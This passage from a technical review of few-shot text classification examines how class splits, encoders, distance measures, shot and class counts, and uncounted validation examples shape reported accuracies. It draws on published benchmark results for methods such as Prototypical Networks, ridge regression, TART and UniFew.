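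Randomly redrawing the classes of Amazon or 20 Newsgroups replaces a hard split with an easy one, but the scores of older methods in the same table may still come from the hard split. For 5-way 5-shot Amazon episodes, Chen, Zhang and colleagues list 85.2% for ContrastNet, averaged over random splits, next to the 81.1% that Bao and colleagues obtained on their hard split. Liu and colleagues took most of their comparison scores from the ContrastNet paper. In 2026, Gao and colleagues returned to the fixed split and compared their own 85.1% with the 87.4% that Liu and colleagues had reached on random splits. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noisy reviews and to category names that fit the reviews poorly, but the harder split may also have contributed.

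Researchers in image recognition have more classes to work with, so they can isolate the effect of the choice of test classes. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) measured how often that choice would put the wrong method first. They compared a Prototypical Network with a ridge-regression method, whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 classes of photographs. They drew 100 test sets of 20 classes each from the 120 and ran 20,000 episodes per method on each set, enough that chance within a test set had little effect. The worse method still came first in 15% of the test sets, and in 25% the better method's lead was more than twice its lead over all 120 classes.

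They repeated the exercise with a pool of 552 classes and varied the number of training and test classes. The true lead is again 0.5 points:

| Training classes | Test classes | Worse method came first | Lead looked more than twice its true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 20% | 23% |
| 351 | 20 | 9% | 15% |
| 64 | 160 | 0% | 7% |
| 351 | 160 | 0% | 1% |

For comparison, when two ordinary image classifiers with the same true difference were tested on a random 100 images per class, their order flipped in 3% of cases. A larger true lead also makes flips less likely. In a similar test with 64 training classes, 20 test classes and a lead of 1 point, the order flipped in 10% of the draws.

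The news and review datasets in the first table have between 7 and 24 test classes and between 8 and 37 training classes. If text behaves like images here, a half-point lead on one of these datasets is very weak evidence of which method is better on new classes in general. Larger leads are more reliable. Gao and colleagues report an average advantage of 9.4 points over the best earlier method with one example per class, which is unlikely to result from an unlucky choice of classes alone.

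The ranking of methods can also depend on how much the test classes differ from the training classes. Setlur and colleagues argue that even a random class split makes the test differ systematically from the training. Methods train on episodes, each built from a set of classes. If training and test episodes came from the same distribution over a modest pool of classes, thousands of training episodes would cover most of the pool, and the test would almost certainly include classes already seen. If the pool were enormous, those training episodes would contain far more than the 64 classes on which such methods usually train. The benchmarks fit neither case, so their training and test episodes come from different distributions even when the classes are split at random.

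They then compared the methods on new photographs of the training classes, where the Prototypical Network did better than a method that fits a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to each support set. On unseen classes from the same collection, the support vector machine did better, scoring 77.7% to the Prototypical Network's 76.2%. But the same method doesn't always do best on unseen classes. The Prototypical Network came first again in a test with pictures of shoes, where the classifier had to recognise combinations of attributes absent from training.

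Arnold and Sha (2021), in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, varied how far apart the training and test classes were. They averaged the encoder's vectors for each image class, then clustered the averages with a penalty that controls this distance. Their method resembles the hard split of Bao and colleagues, but it can produce a range of splits from one dataset. On the most difficult splits, methods that adjust the encoder on each support set beat methods that only compare vectors. Other work had suggested that a good fixed encoder might be all that few-shot classification needs, so the choice of split can affect whether a researcher concludes that adjusting the encoder is necessary.

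A simple improvement would be to report the distance between training and test classes along with the score. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests in which a model learns groups of classes one after another. The standard random division of a popular image dataset into groups does not specify how similar the classes in a group are, so a method may have scored well on either related or unrelated tasks. For text, a researcher could redraw the split several times under a domain rule, as Dopierre and colleagues did for HWU64, and publish the similarity between training and test classes for each draw.

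The same applies to the validation classes, which researchers also use to decide when to stop training. Setlur and colleagues found that the version of a model with the best validation score is often not the best on the test classes. On one image benchmark with a themed split, choosing by validation score lowered the test score by 0.7 to 1.2 points, about the same as the gap between competing methods. Choosing well is even harder on the text datasets, because 20 Newsgroups, Amazon, Reuters and HuffPost have five validation classes each, enough for only one 5-way set. In 20 Newsgroups all five are computer forums, so researchers pick the version that best distinguishes computer forums from each other and then test it on politics and religion.

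## Whether the score reflects the learning method or the text encoder

The main comparison by Bao and colleagues gives a partial answer, because every system in it starts from the same pretrained fastText vectors, one per word. The researchers combined a text's word vectors in several ways and paired each way with several learning methods. The table gives average accuracy on 5-way episodes from six datasets (the first five in the earlier table, plus FewRel). The figure before each slash is for one example per class, and the figure after it is for five.

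| How the word vectors are merged | Nearest neighbour | Prototypical Network | MAML | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 43.3 / 58.2 | 40.1 / 47.4 | 41.2 / 51.9 | 48.1 / 69.9 |
| Average weighted by rarity (IDF) | 44.7 / 60.5 | 41.8 / 54.2 | 45.3 / 59.4 | 52.6 / 74.1 |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | – | 40.1 / 48.7 | 42.6 / 54.9 | 46.1 / 61.2 |
| Learned word weights | – | 51.7 / 70.9 | – | 60.1 / 78.0 |

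The nearest-neighbour rule gives each query the label of the closest support text. MAML uses the training classes to find starting weights from which a network can adapt to a support set in a few training steps. The bottom right corner shows Bao and colleagues' method, ridge regression with learned word weights.

Ridge regression beats the Prototypical Network in every row. With five examples per class, its lead is 22.5 points on plain averages, 19.9 on rarity-weighted averages and 12.5 on the convolutional network. The effect of how the vectors are merged depends on the method. Compared with rarity weighting, learned weights add 16.7 points to the Prototypical Network but only 3.9 to ridge regression. The score therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for the method and the representation.

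The table also shows that some methods score well while learning little from the training classes. Ridge regression on rarity-weighted vectors averages 74.1%, though it takes from those classes only word counts, the strength of its penalty, and two constants that rescale its outputs without changing the predicted class. The Prototypical Network on the convolutional network learns far more from the training classes but scores 25 points lower. It also scores 9.5 points lower than the nearest-neighbour rule on plain averages, which learns nothing from them.

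Episodes were not clearly the best way to train the convolutional network either. Bao and colleagues also trained it as a conventional classifier on the training classes, then fine-tuned it on each support set. The resulting classifier averaged 63.2% with five examples per class, higher than any of the three episode-trained methods with the same network.

### How the learned word weights work

The learned weights rest on the two word statistics described earlier. The rarity of a word w is

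s(w) = 0.001 / (0.001 + P(w)),

where P(w) is the word's share of all words in the training classes. A word that makes up 5% of the text gets 0.02, and a word that occurs once in 100,000 words gets 0.99.

The statistic for how strongly the word points to one class is

t(w) = 1 / H(w),

where H(w) is the entropy of the class probabilities given the word, which a simple linear classifier estimates from the support set. Entropy is high when the probabilities are even. If a word fits five classes equally well, H is 1.61 (with natural logarithms) and t is 0.62. If one class has a probability of 90% and the other four share the rest equally, H falls to 0.46 and t rises to about 2.2.

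A small recurrent network, which processes a text word by word in both directions, turns these two numbers into a weight for each word. The weights of a text add up to one, and the text's vector is the weighted sum of its word vectors. The exact solution of the ridge regression is then

W = Φᵀ (ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Y.

Each row of Φ is the vector of one support text, the matching row of Y has a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. In a 5-way 5-shot episode, the program only inverts a 25 × 25 matrix. To classify a query, it multiplies the query's vector by W and picks the class with the highest result. Meta-training backpropagates the query errors through this formula to update the recurrent network.

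The weights can therefore change with the episode. In one Reuters article about Finnish unemployment, the word "statistical" gets a low weight when the other classes are also economic indicators, such as retail sales and consumer production, but a high weight when the other classes are cocoa, aluminium, copper and reserves.

Bao and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Without the rarity statistic, average 1-shot accuracy fell from 60.1% to 54.2%, and without the class statistic it fell to 58.1%. Adding the word vectors themselves to the recurrent network's input also lowered accuracy, to 54.8% with one example per class and 73.4% with five, which is lower than ridge regression achieves with plain rarity weights. Meta-training helped only when the network was limited to learning general rules about word statistics and could not learn which particular words mattered in the training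 classes.

This is good evidence that the learning method matters, but only for one set of pretrained vectors. Bao and colleagues also tested HuffPost and FewRel with BERT, a pretrained network from 2018 that computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. With BERT and five examples per class, their method's score rose from 83.5% to 88.1% on FewRel but fell from 63.5% to 63.0% on HuffPost. They suggest that relations between entities depend on context, while a few keywords are usually enough to classify a headline. Some simpler methods did much worse on HuffPost with BERT. With one example per class, the nearest-neighbour rule's score fell from 31.4% to 23.2%, barely above chance.

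### The same encoder for every method

In 2021, Dopierre and colleagues gave every method the same encoder, a BERT model they had trained further on the texts of each dataset to predict hidden words. They also tried different distance measures.

In one of their tests, the classifier has to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The test reviews cover books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and the training reviews cover other products. The labels mean the same thing throughout, so this tests new product types more than new classes. The other tests use 5-way 5-shot episodes with unseen classes from CLINC150, the Liu intent dataset and TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for. In the table, the Matching and Prototypical Networks with BERT use Euclidean distance.

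| Method | Sentiment, original encoders | Sentiment, BERT | CLINC150 | Liu | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Network | 65.7 | 82.9 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.6 |
| Prototypical Network | 68.2 | 82.6 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 79.2 |
| Relation Network | 83.1 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 69.0 | 48.6 |
| Induction Network | 85.6 | 80.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 33.9 |
| Plain classifier | – | 79.8 | 97.2 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

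A Relation Network replaces the fixed distance measure with a learned comparison between a query and a prototype. The Induction Network of Geng and colleagues adds dynamic routing, which combines a class's support vectors by adjusting each one's weight over three rounds instead of taking their mean.

The sentiment results support the suspicion about encoders. With the original encoders, the Induction Network led the Prototypical Network by 17.4 points. With BERT and freshly drawn support sets, it trailed by 2.3 points, and all five methods scored within 3.5 points of each other. The Induction Network's earlier lead disappeared once the competing methods had an equally good encoder, so that lead is not good evidence that its design was a large advance.

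Matching and Prototypical Networks do well with no trainable parts besides the encoder, which leads Dopierre and colleagues to suspect that the encoder does most of the learning. But on the Liu dataset, the plain classifier trails the Prototypical Network by 12 points with the same encoder, so the choice of method still matters even with a good encoder. The gap is only 1.2 points on CLINC150, where scores of 97% or 98% leave little room for methods to differ.

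The distance measure can affect the score more than the choice of few-shot method. On the Liu dataset, a Matching Network scores 81.0% with cosine similarity and 89.1% with Euclidean distance. Switching from the Matching Network to the Prototypical Network, with Euclidean distance in both, adds only 2.7 points.

Dopierre and colleagues kept BERT frozen when testing the plain classifier, but they adjusted BERT along with the linear classifier in each training episode. The 97.2% on CLINC150 therefore shows that a simple method can do well after training on labelled texts of other classes, but not how well BERT would do without such training.

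### Why the Induction Network scored 43.8%

On CLINC150, the Induction Network scored less than half as high as a method that averages vectors. Dopierre and colleagues conclude that it suits sentiment classification better than intent classification. Geng and colleagues had tested it on intents, but they used a private dataset, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The low score could also be due to a flaw in the new implementation.

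Several details support this. The network also did badly on the training classes, so it had not simply overfitted them. With only two classes per episode, where guessing gives 50%, it reached 74.9% on CLINC150, while the Prototypical Network reached 99.5%. Even on sentiment, with the same support texts as before, it scored 79.3% with BERT, down from 85.6% with its original, weaker encoder. Dopierre and colleagues consider that close enough to confirm the earlier result, but a better encoder should not normally lower the score by six points.

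The learned comparison may be hard to train on top of BERT because it uses 100 square matrices, each as wide as the text vector. With standard BERT's 768-entry vectors, that makes about 59 million weights. But the table's version of the Relation Network uses the same kind of comparison and still scored 77.8% on CLINC150, so the remaining 34 points must come from dynamic routing or from how it was implemented and trained.

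Results from Bao and colleagues suggest that dynamic routing is not the problem. In one experiment they kept the Induction Network's dynamic routing but added their learned word weights and replaced its learned comparison with a nearest-neighbour rule. This version averaged 53.3% with one example per class and 70.7% with five. A Prototypical Network, which takes the mean of each class's examples instead of routing, did about as well with the same kind of word weights, averaging 51.7% and 70.9%.

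But their results also suggest that the original design is weak. Their implementation of the full Induction Network averaged 39.0% and 45.6% over the six datasets, below both the nearest-neighbour rule and the Prototypical Network on the convolutional network. It also failed in a different way, by overfitting the training classes. The 43.8% figure is therefore probably too low to be a fair measure of the Induction Network, but two independent implementations support ranking the method below Prototypical Networks.

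### What meta-training adds to a pretrained model

Meta-training on other classes may still help, even when the encoder is good. Bragg and colleagues test this directly by reporting results with and without meta-training.

Their model, UniFew, starts from a version of the language model T5 that other researchers had trained to answer multiple-choice questions. UniFew presents each text as a question, with the episode's class names as the possible answers. For each test episode with labelled examples, it trains on the support set for 400 steps. The averages below cover unseen classes from Amazon, FewRel, HuffPost, 20 Newsgroups and Reuters.

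| Examples per class | Classes per episode | Without meta-training | With meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 10 | 59.5 | 75.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| 1 to 5, varying by class | 5 to 10 | 75.8 | 80.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 84.7 | 87.9 |

Meta-training adds about 16 points when the model has only the class names, 9 with one example per class and 3 with five. The model can apparently learn some of the same things from the support set. This is clearest on FewRel, where the model has to handle an unusual question format with marked entities. Meta-training raised the zero-shot score from 52.5% to 79.4%, but the few-shot score only from 79.2% to 87.2%. On Reuters the few-shot gain was 1.8 points, since the model already scored 94.5% without meta-training.

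These gains are large enough to show that the pretrained model alone doesn't explain the scores, but they don't show that the model learned how to learn. The meta-training data also included labelled data for other tasks, such as judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Bragg and colleagues did not compare training in episodes with conventional training on the same data. Their experiment therefore measures the benefit of training on a large collection of labelled texts, and the episodes may have contributed little.

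Pretraining still accounts for more of the progress since 2019. On the same five datasets and class splits, Bao and colleagues' method averages 61.4% with one example per class and 78.5% with five. UniFew beats it by 13.4 and 6.2 points without meta-training. Some of that lead may come from the class names, which Bao and colleagues' method does not use.

### Later scores on the same datasets

Later papers allow a longer comparison on HuffPost, Amazon, Reuters and 20 Newsgroups. The table gives average 5-way accuracy over these four datasets.

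| System | Pretrained model | Labelled training classes | Class split | Extra information | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression with rarity weights | fastText | Word counts and three constants | Fixed | None | 52.9 | 74.1 |
| Bao and colleagues | fastText | Yes | Fixed | None | 59.9 | 77.2 |
| MLADA | fastText | Yes | Fixed | None | 63.9 | 81.4 |
| TART | fastText | Yes | Fixed | None | 69.0 | 82.3 |
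| TART | BERT | Yes | Fixed | None | 70.1 | 83.4 |
| Distribution estimation | BERT | Yes | Random | Unlabelled queries | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| Anchor generation | BERT and GPT2-XL | No | Random | Class descriptions | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| UniFew | T5 | No | Fixed | Class names | 74.6 | 83.7 |
| UniFew with meta-training | T5 | Yes | Fixed | Class names | 82.5 | 86.6 |

The rows with fastText are the best evidence for progress in learning methods. *Meta-Learning Adversarial Domain Adaptation Network for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduced MLADA, which keeps the word vectors and ridge regression of Bao and colleagues but learns the word weights differently. One network produces the weights, and a second is trained to predict from them whether a text belongs to the episode's classes or to other training classes. The first network is trained to make this prediction difficult,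 so that the word weights contain little information about particular classes.

TART, by Lei and colleagues, computes a new transformation for each episode. During training, it learns a set of widely spaced reference points. At test time, it finds a matrix that moves each prototype onto its own reference point, applies the same matrix to the queries, and compares distances. Like ridge regression, this fits part of the classifier to the support set by least squares. TART's average was 9.1 points higher than that of Bao and colleagues' method with one example per class and 5.1 points higher with five, using the same pretrained vectors.

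Replacing fastText with BERT raised each of TART's averages by only 1.1 points. The effect varied a lot between datasets. With one example per class, TART gained 6.2 points on 20 Newsgroups and lost 5.3 on Reuters. In this comparison, the learning method mattered much more than the encoder. UniFew's results are consistent with this, because its pretrained model differs from fastText much more than BERT does. That model had already been trained to answer questions, and it can use the class names.

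Some published comparisons do not show these differences. With one example per class, the distribution-estimation paper by Liu and colleagues reports 42.7% for a Prototypical Network and 72.4% for its own method. The 42.7% matches the figure in Han and colleagues, who used fastText on a fixed class split. Liu and colleagues' method is also a Prototypical Network, but it uses BERT, random class splits and 20 artificial examples per class, which it generates using the unlabelled queries. The 29.7-point gap reflects all these changes together.

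Even the ranking of two methods may change in a new comparison. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Liberating Seen Classes*, tested Bao and colleagues' method and Han and colleagues' method, MLADA, on five random class splits. Bao and colleagues' method averaged 60.3% with one example per class and 79.8% with five, while MLADA, which had earlier led by about four points, averaged 59.9% and 75.0%. They drew only ten test episodes per split, so chance could explain some of the reversal.

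Their own method, anchor generation, uses no labelled training classes. The language model GPT2-XL first generates up to 1,000 texts for each new class from a description such as "a news headline about" the topic. The method keeps 20 texts per class, favouring those close to the class average, and adds the real support examples. It then trains BERT on pairs of these texts to predict whether both belong to the same class. A query gets the class of the text it matches best.

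Anchor generation, which doesn't train on other classes, scored 69.1% on HuffPost with one labelled headline per class. ContrastNet, which does train on them, scored 50.5% in the same comparison. But anchor generation reached 68.4% with no labelled headlines, so the labelled examples added only 0.7 points. Nearly all of its accuracy above chance therefore comes from the class descriptions and from what GPT2-XL and BERT learned in pretraining. Labelled examples matter more on 20 Newsgroups, where its accuracy rose from 68.8% with none to 73.1% with one per class and 82.9% with five.

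### Frozen embeddings with simple classifiers

The encoder's role is easiest to measure when nobody trains it on the task. Colombo, Pellegrain and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transductive Learning for Textual Few-Shot Classification in API-based Embedding Models*. They imagined a company that can get text vectors from an outside provider but cannot change the provider's model. The company fits a small classifier on its own computer and keeps its labels private. Nothing is trained before the episode, so no classes need to be set aside for training.

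With vectors from OpenAI's text-davinci, the choice between a linear classifier and a prototype-based one made almost no difference to the F1 score. The evaluation used 1,000 episodes per dataset, drawn from intents, emotions, tweets and product reviews. On 5-way 5-shot episodes, the linear classifier averaged 72.7 and the prototype-based one averaged 72.5. With ten examples per class, the scores were 75.5 and 75.4.

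The choice of encoder made a large difference. Averaged over all the encoders tested, the linear classifier scored 53.9 on 5-way 5-shot episodes, 18.8 points less than with text-davinci. That average includes multilingual models, so the comparison is rough. Within both the RoBERTa family and its multilingual counterpart, larger models scored lower.

The learning method can still improve or ruin the result when the encoder is frozen. Colombo and colleagues also tried methods that use the unlabelled queries while fitting the classifier. The best one, which rewards predictions that are confident but spread over the classes, raised the text-davinci score from 72.7 to 75.0. Another, which rewards only confidence, scored 20.0, probably because a classifier can be confident about every query by assigning them all to the same class. Prompting text-davinci with the labelled examples scored 74.3, slightly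 more than the linear classifier, but cost about 60 times as much.

All of these encoders date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures don't measure how much a learning method would add to the embedding models of 2026. That year, Gao and colleagues still got a large improvement with one example per class by moving support vectors towards the class names, without changing their encoder.

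## How the numbers of examples and classes change accuracy

Most few-shot scores for text come from episodes with one or five examples per class. This practice goes back to Vinyals and colleagues, who described a typical support set as having about five classes and up to five examples of each. They tested their network on handwritten characters with one and five examples per class and with 5 and 20 classes. Bao and colleagues used the same two example counts for text, and Bragg and colleagues later set a maximum of five, partly to follow them. One is the smallest possible number of examples, but nothing in the method requires five.

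### What extra examples do

A prototype varies less when it averages more examples. If the vectors of one class have variance σ² around their centre in a given direction, a prototype made from K independent examples has variance σ²/K in that direction. With five examples, the prototype's typical error is 45% of what it is with one.

The query scatters too, and extra examples do nothing about that. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, worked out the consequences for Prototypical Networks, assuming that every class follows a normal distribution with the same spread. The difference between a query and the prototype of its own class has variance

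σ² × (1 + 1/K).

The factor in brackets is 2 with one example, 1.2 with five and 1.1 with ten, and it never falls below 1. Going from one example to five therefore removes 80% of the variance that extra examples can remove, and going from five to ten removes another 10%.

In the same model, the right prototype's average lead over a wrong one, measured as a difference in squared distances, equals the squared distance between the two class centres for every K. Extra examples make the lead vary less but do not increase its average. If the encoder places two classes very close together, the average lead is tiny and extra examples help little.

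Bao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The table compares their method with a Prototypical Network built on a convolutional network, both tested on 5-way episodes.

| Dataset | Bao and colleagues' method, 1 and 5 shots | Gain | Prototypical Network, 1 and 5 shots | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 52.1 / 68.3 | 16.2 | 29.6 / 35.0 | 5.4 |
| Amazon | 62.6 / 81.1 | 18.5 | 34.0 / 44.4 | 10.4 |
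| HuffPost | 43.0 / 63.5 | 20.5 | 33.4 / 44.2 | 10.8 |
| RCV1 | 54.1 / 75.3 | 21.2 | 28.4 / 29.3 | 0.9 |
| Reuters | 81.8 / 96.0 | 14.2 | 65.2 / 74.3 | 9.1 |
| FewRel | 67.1 / 83.5 | 16.4 | 49.7 / 65.1 | 15.4 |

On RCV1, four more examples per class raised the accuracy of Bao and colleagues' method by 21 points and that of the Prototypical Network by less than one point. The Prototypical Network's encoder probably fails to separate those classes, so averaging more examples helps little. Gains in points can also mislead when a method has few errors left to remove. Bao and colleagues' method gained the fewest points on Reuters, but its error rate there fell by more than three quarters, from 18.2% to 4.0%, compared with only about a third on HuffPost.

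Bao and colleagues also compared their method with a convolutional network trained with ordinary full supervision. Their 5-shot accuracy was about the same as that of the supervised network with 50 training examples. They do not specify whether 50 is the total or the number per class, so the supervised network had either twice or ten times as many examples of the five classes. The few-shot method had also learned from thousands of labelled texts of other classes.

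The number of examples used in meta-training also affects accuracy. Cao and colleagues found that an image network trained on 10-shot episodes scored 9 points lower on 1-shot tests than one trained on 1-shot episodes. They argue that training with few examples mostly teaches the encoder to reduce the scatter within classes, while training with many mostly teaches it to push class centres apart. An encoder trained with many examples is therefore less accurate when a prototype is computed from a single example.

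This is a problem for the bank, which cannot know in advance how many messages of a new type its staff will find. Cao and colleagues address it by using the training classes again after meta-training. They keep the directions in which class centres differ a lot and examples within a class vary little, and drop the others. The same network then works well with different numbers of examples.

### More classes, lower scores

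Adding classes to an episode gives each query more wrong answers to choose from. Dopierre and colleagues measured the effect with two to five classes, always with five examples of each. These are the scores of their Prototypical Network on the TREC questions:

| Classes | Chance level | Accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 92.6% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 87.6% | 0.81 |
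| 4 | 25% | 82.0% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 20% | 79.2% | 0.74 |

The last column rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

For two classes, the chance-corrected accuracy is (0.926 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.85, and for five it is (0.792 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.74. Most of the decline therefore remains after correcting for chance. The correction sets chance to 0 and perfect accuracy to 1 for every N, but a 5-way episode is still harder than a 2-way episode because the classifier must rule out four wrong classes instead of one.

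The correction matters most for weak classifiers. The Induction Network's accuracy of 74.9% on 2-way CLINC150 episodes is only halfway between chance (50%) and 100%. With five classes, its corrected accuracy is 0.30.

Small episodes can also hide differences between methods. On the Liu intent dataset, a plain classifier trailed the Prototypical Network by 3.1 points with two classes and by 12.0 with five. The number of classes can even change which method scores higher. Dopierre and colleagues tested two versions of the Relation Network on that dataset, and the version that led by 0.8 points with two classes trailed by 3.9 with five. Changing the number of examples per class can also reverse the order. In Bao and colleagues' tests on Reuters with a convolutional network, ridge regression beat fine-tuning by half a point with one example per class and lost by 3.1 points with five.

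### From five classes to fifty

A help desk with fifty new request types has to choose among all fifty, not among five. A rough way to extrapolate is to treat each wrong class as a separate contest. If a query beats each wrong class with probability p, and the contests are independent, the accuracy with N classes is

p^(N − 1).

A 2-way test measures p directly. On CLINC150, the Prototypical Network scored 99.5% with two classes, which predicts 0.995⁴ = 98.0% with five, and the measured accuracy was 98.4%. For all 50 test classes, the formula predicts 0.995⁴⁹, or about 78%. Small errors in p have a much larger effect with this many classes. Rounding 99.5% to one decimal place alone makes the prediction uncertain by about 2 points in either direction.

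Further comparisons suggest that the formula underestimates accuracy. The table shows the formula applied to published pairs of scores. The Banking77 scores come from Gao and colleagues, and the last three rows are 1-shot tests by Vinyals and colleagues on handwritten characters.

| Test | Score with fewer classes | Predicted with more | Measured with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 2 to 5 classes | 92.6 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
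| Liu, 2 to 5 | 97.4 | 90.0 | 91.8 |
| CLINC150, 2 to 5 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Banking77, 10 to 15 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 81.0 |
| Characters, Matching Network, 5 to 20 | 98.1 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Characters, conventional classifier's features, 5 to 20 | 80.0 | 34.6 | 69.5 |
| Characters, raw pixels, 5 to 20 | 41.7 | 1.6 | 26.7 |

Every prediction is too low, and some are implausible. For example, the 1.6% for raw pixels is below the 5% expected from guessing. Training might explain part of the difference in the first three rows, because Dopierre and colleagues normally trained with the same number of classes per episode as in the test, and harder training episodes can produce a better encoder. But training can't explain the difference for raw pixels, because comparing them involves no training.

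The main reason is that a query's comparisons with different wrong classes are not independent. For easy queries, the correct class outscores nearly every wrong class, while for hard queries, many wrong classes score higher. Suppose the correct class always scores highest for half the queries and outscores a random wrong class 60% of the time for the other half. The 2-way accuracy is 80%, so the formula predicts 0.8¹⁹ = 1.4% with 20 classes. The true accuracy is 50%, because the easy half is still always classified correctly.

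Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, derived the correct relationship. For a given query, let u be the probability that the right class outscores a randomly drawn wrong class. The expected N-way accuracy is the average of u^(N − 1) over all queries. The rough formula instead raises the average of u to the power N − 1, which gives a lower number whenever u differs between queries.

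The spread of u can greatly change the accuracy predicted for many classes. Suppose the correct class ranks above every wrong class for 96.6% of the CLINC150 queries, and above a random wrong class 85% of the time for the other 3.4%. This reproduces all four measured scores for two to five classes to within 0.1 points. It also implies an accuracy of 97% over all 50 classes instead of 78%, and the small episodes cannot distinguish between the two.

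A 5-way accuracy of 98.4% means that accuracy over all 50 classes is between about 80% and 98.4%. If the classifier scores just one of the 49 wrong classes above a query's correct class, that wrong class appears in a 5-way episode with probability 4/49, or 8.2%. Queries with several such classes are misclassified more often. Since the 5-way error rate is 1.6%, at most about 20% of queries can have any such class, and only those queries are misclassified when all 50 classes are present.

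Zheng and colleagues make two assumptions that few-shot tests often break:

- The classes are random draws from one population. If the bank's next ten request types are all variants of "card not arrived", accuracy will fall faster than a test on varied classes suggests.
- The classifier scores each class without regard to the others. A Prototypical Network does this once its encoder is fixed, since each prototype depends only on its own examples. In ridge regression, adding a class can change the scores of the existing ones, and the same is true of a language model that reads all the examples in one prompt.

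Even when both assumptions hold, predictions for many more classes than were measured can be inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues estimate the distribution of u from the accuracies at smaller class counts. In their simulations with 500 known classes, the typical error at the worst noise level was 3.2 points when predicting accuracy for 1,000 classes and 9.8 points for 10,000. In *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020) trained a neural network to make such predictions from the classifier's scores as well as its accuracies. Its predictions were considerably more accurate on simulations and on data from object detection, face recognition and brain decoding, but the method also requires the learned representation to stay the same when classes are added.

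A tester who already has 50 held-out classes can avoid extrapolating by giving the classifier examples of all 50 at once. If the classifier scores each class separately, one such test is also enough to calculate the expected accuracy for every smaller number of classes. Zheng and colleagues do this by counting how many wrong classes score below the right one for each query. If the right class comes second of 50, the query is wrong in the full test but would be right in 45/49, or 92%, of the possible 5-way episodes.

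Some published tests evaluate language models with examples in the prompt and all 77 or 150 intents as possible answers. These tests hold out no classes, so they cannot confirm the estimate for the Prototypical Network.

### Episodes with varying numbers

In FLEX, Bragg and colleagues vary N and K so that researchers cannot tune a method to one combination. For each few-shot episode with unseen classes, their program follows three steps:

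1. Draw N at random from 5 to 10, or up to the number of available classes if there are fewer than 10.
2. For each of the N classes separately, draw K at random from 1 to 5.
3. Draw the support texts, and test on the same number of queries from every class.

An episode might have six classes with 1, 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3 examples. The support set can contain 5 to 50 texts, with an average of three per class. The minimum number of classes, N, matches earlier tests, and the maximum keeps the support set small enough for methods that put all the examples in a prompt.

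Correcting for chance makes it easier to compare results across different numbers of classes. Without meta-training, UniFew scored only one point higher on the variable episodes than on 5-way 1-shot episodes, but chance accuracy was also lower on the variable episodes, at about 15% compared with 20% for five classes. The corrected scores are 0.69 on 5-way 1-shot episodes, 0.72 on the variable episodes and 0.81 on 5-way 5-shot episodes, so the extra classes in the variable episodes offset much of the benefit of the extra examples.

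When classes have unequal numbers of examples, a plain Prototypical Network will also tend to favour those with more. Balanced episodes cannot reveal this bias, which will usually work against the newest request types because they have the fewest examples. In the model of Cao and colleagues, the scatter of a prototype adds V/K to its expected squared distance from every query, where V is the class's total variance over all directions and K is its number of examples. If two classes have the same V and their centres are equally close to a query, the squared distance to a class with one example is therefore 0.8V greater on average than to a class with five.

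### Examples missing from the shot count

The K in a K-shot score counts only the support examples. Researchers may have used many other texts to choose the settings, and these uncounted examples can also raise the score.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of test. In "tuned" few-shot learning, the researcher chooses settings with a large set of labelled examples from the task itself. In "multi-distribution" few-shot learning, the extra data come from other tasks. The usual episode test is of this kind, because its validation classes differ from its test classes. In "true" few-shot learning, the researcher has only the few examples and must use them for everything, including choosing settings.

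Some researchers think it is wrong to call an evaluation few-shot if it uses hundreds of labelled validation examples, because the classifier could have trained on them. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary supervised classifier that uses the same total number of labelled examples.

To measure how much the hidden examples help, Perez and colleagues tested nine language models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. The models completed factual statements, such as a person's place of birth, for 41 kinds of relation. Each model received five examples, and the prompt could be worded in about a dozen ways. The researchers tried to pick the best wording using only those five examples. In one method, cross-validation, they hid one example at a time and checked how well the model predicted it from the other four.

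The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points lower than the wordings that did best on held-out examples. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random. Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, a method that adjusts a language model's weights, on eight other tasks. Choosing its settings without extra examples lowered its performance by 2% to 10%.

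All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. But the objection to the shot count applies however much wording affects accuracy. One comparison by Bragg and colleagues includes LM-BFF, a prompt-based method whose published 16-shot results use 32 examples per class, 16 for training and 16 for choosing settings.

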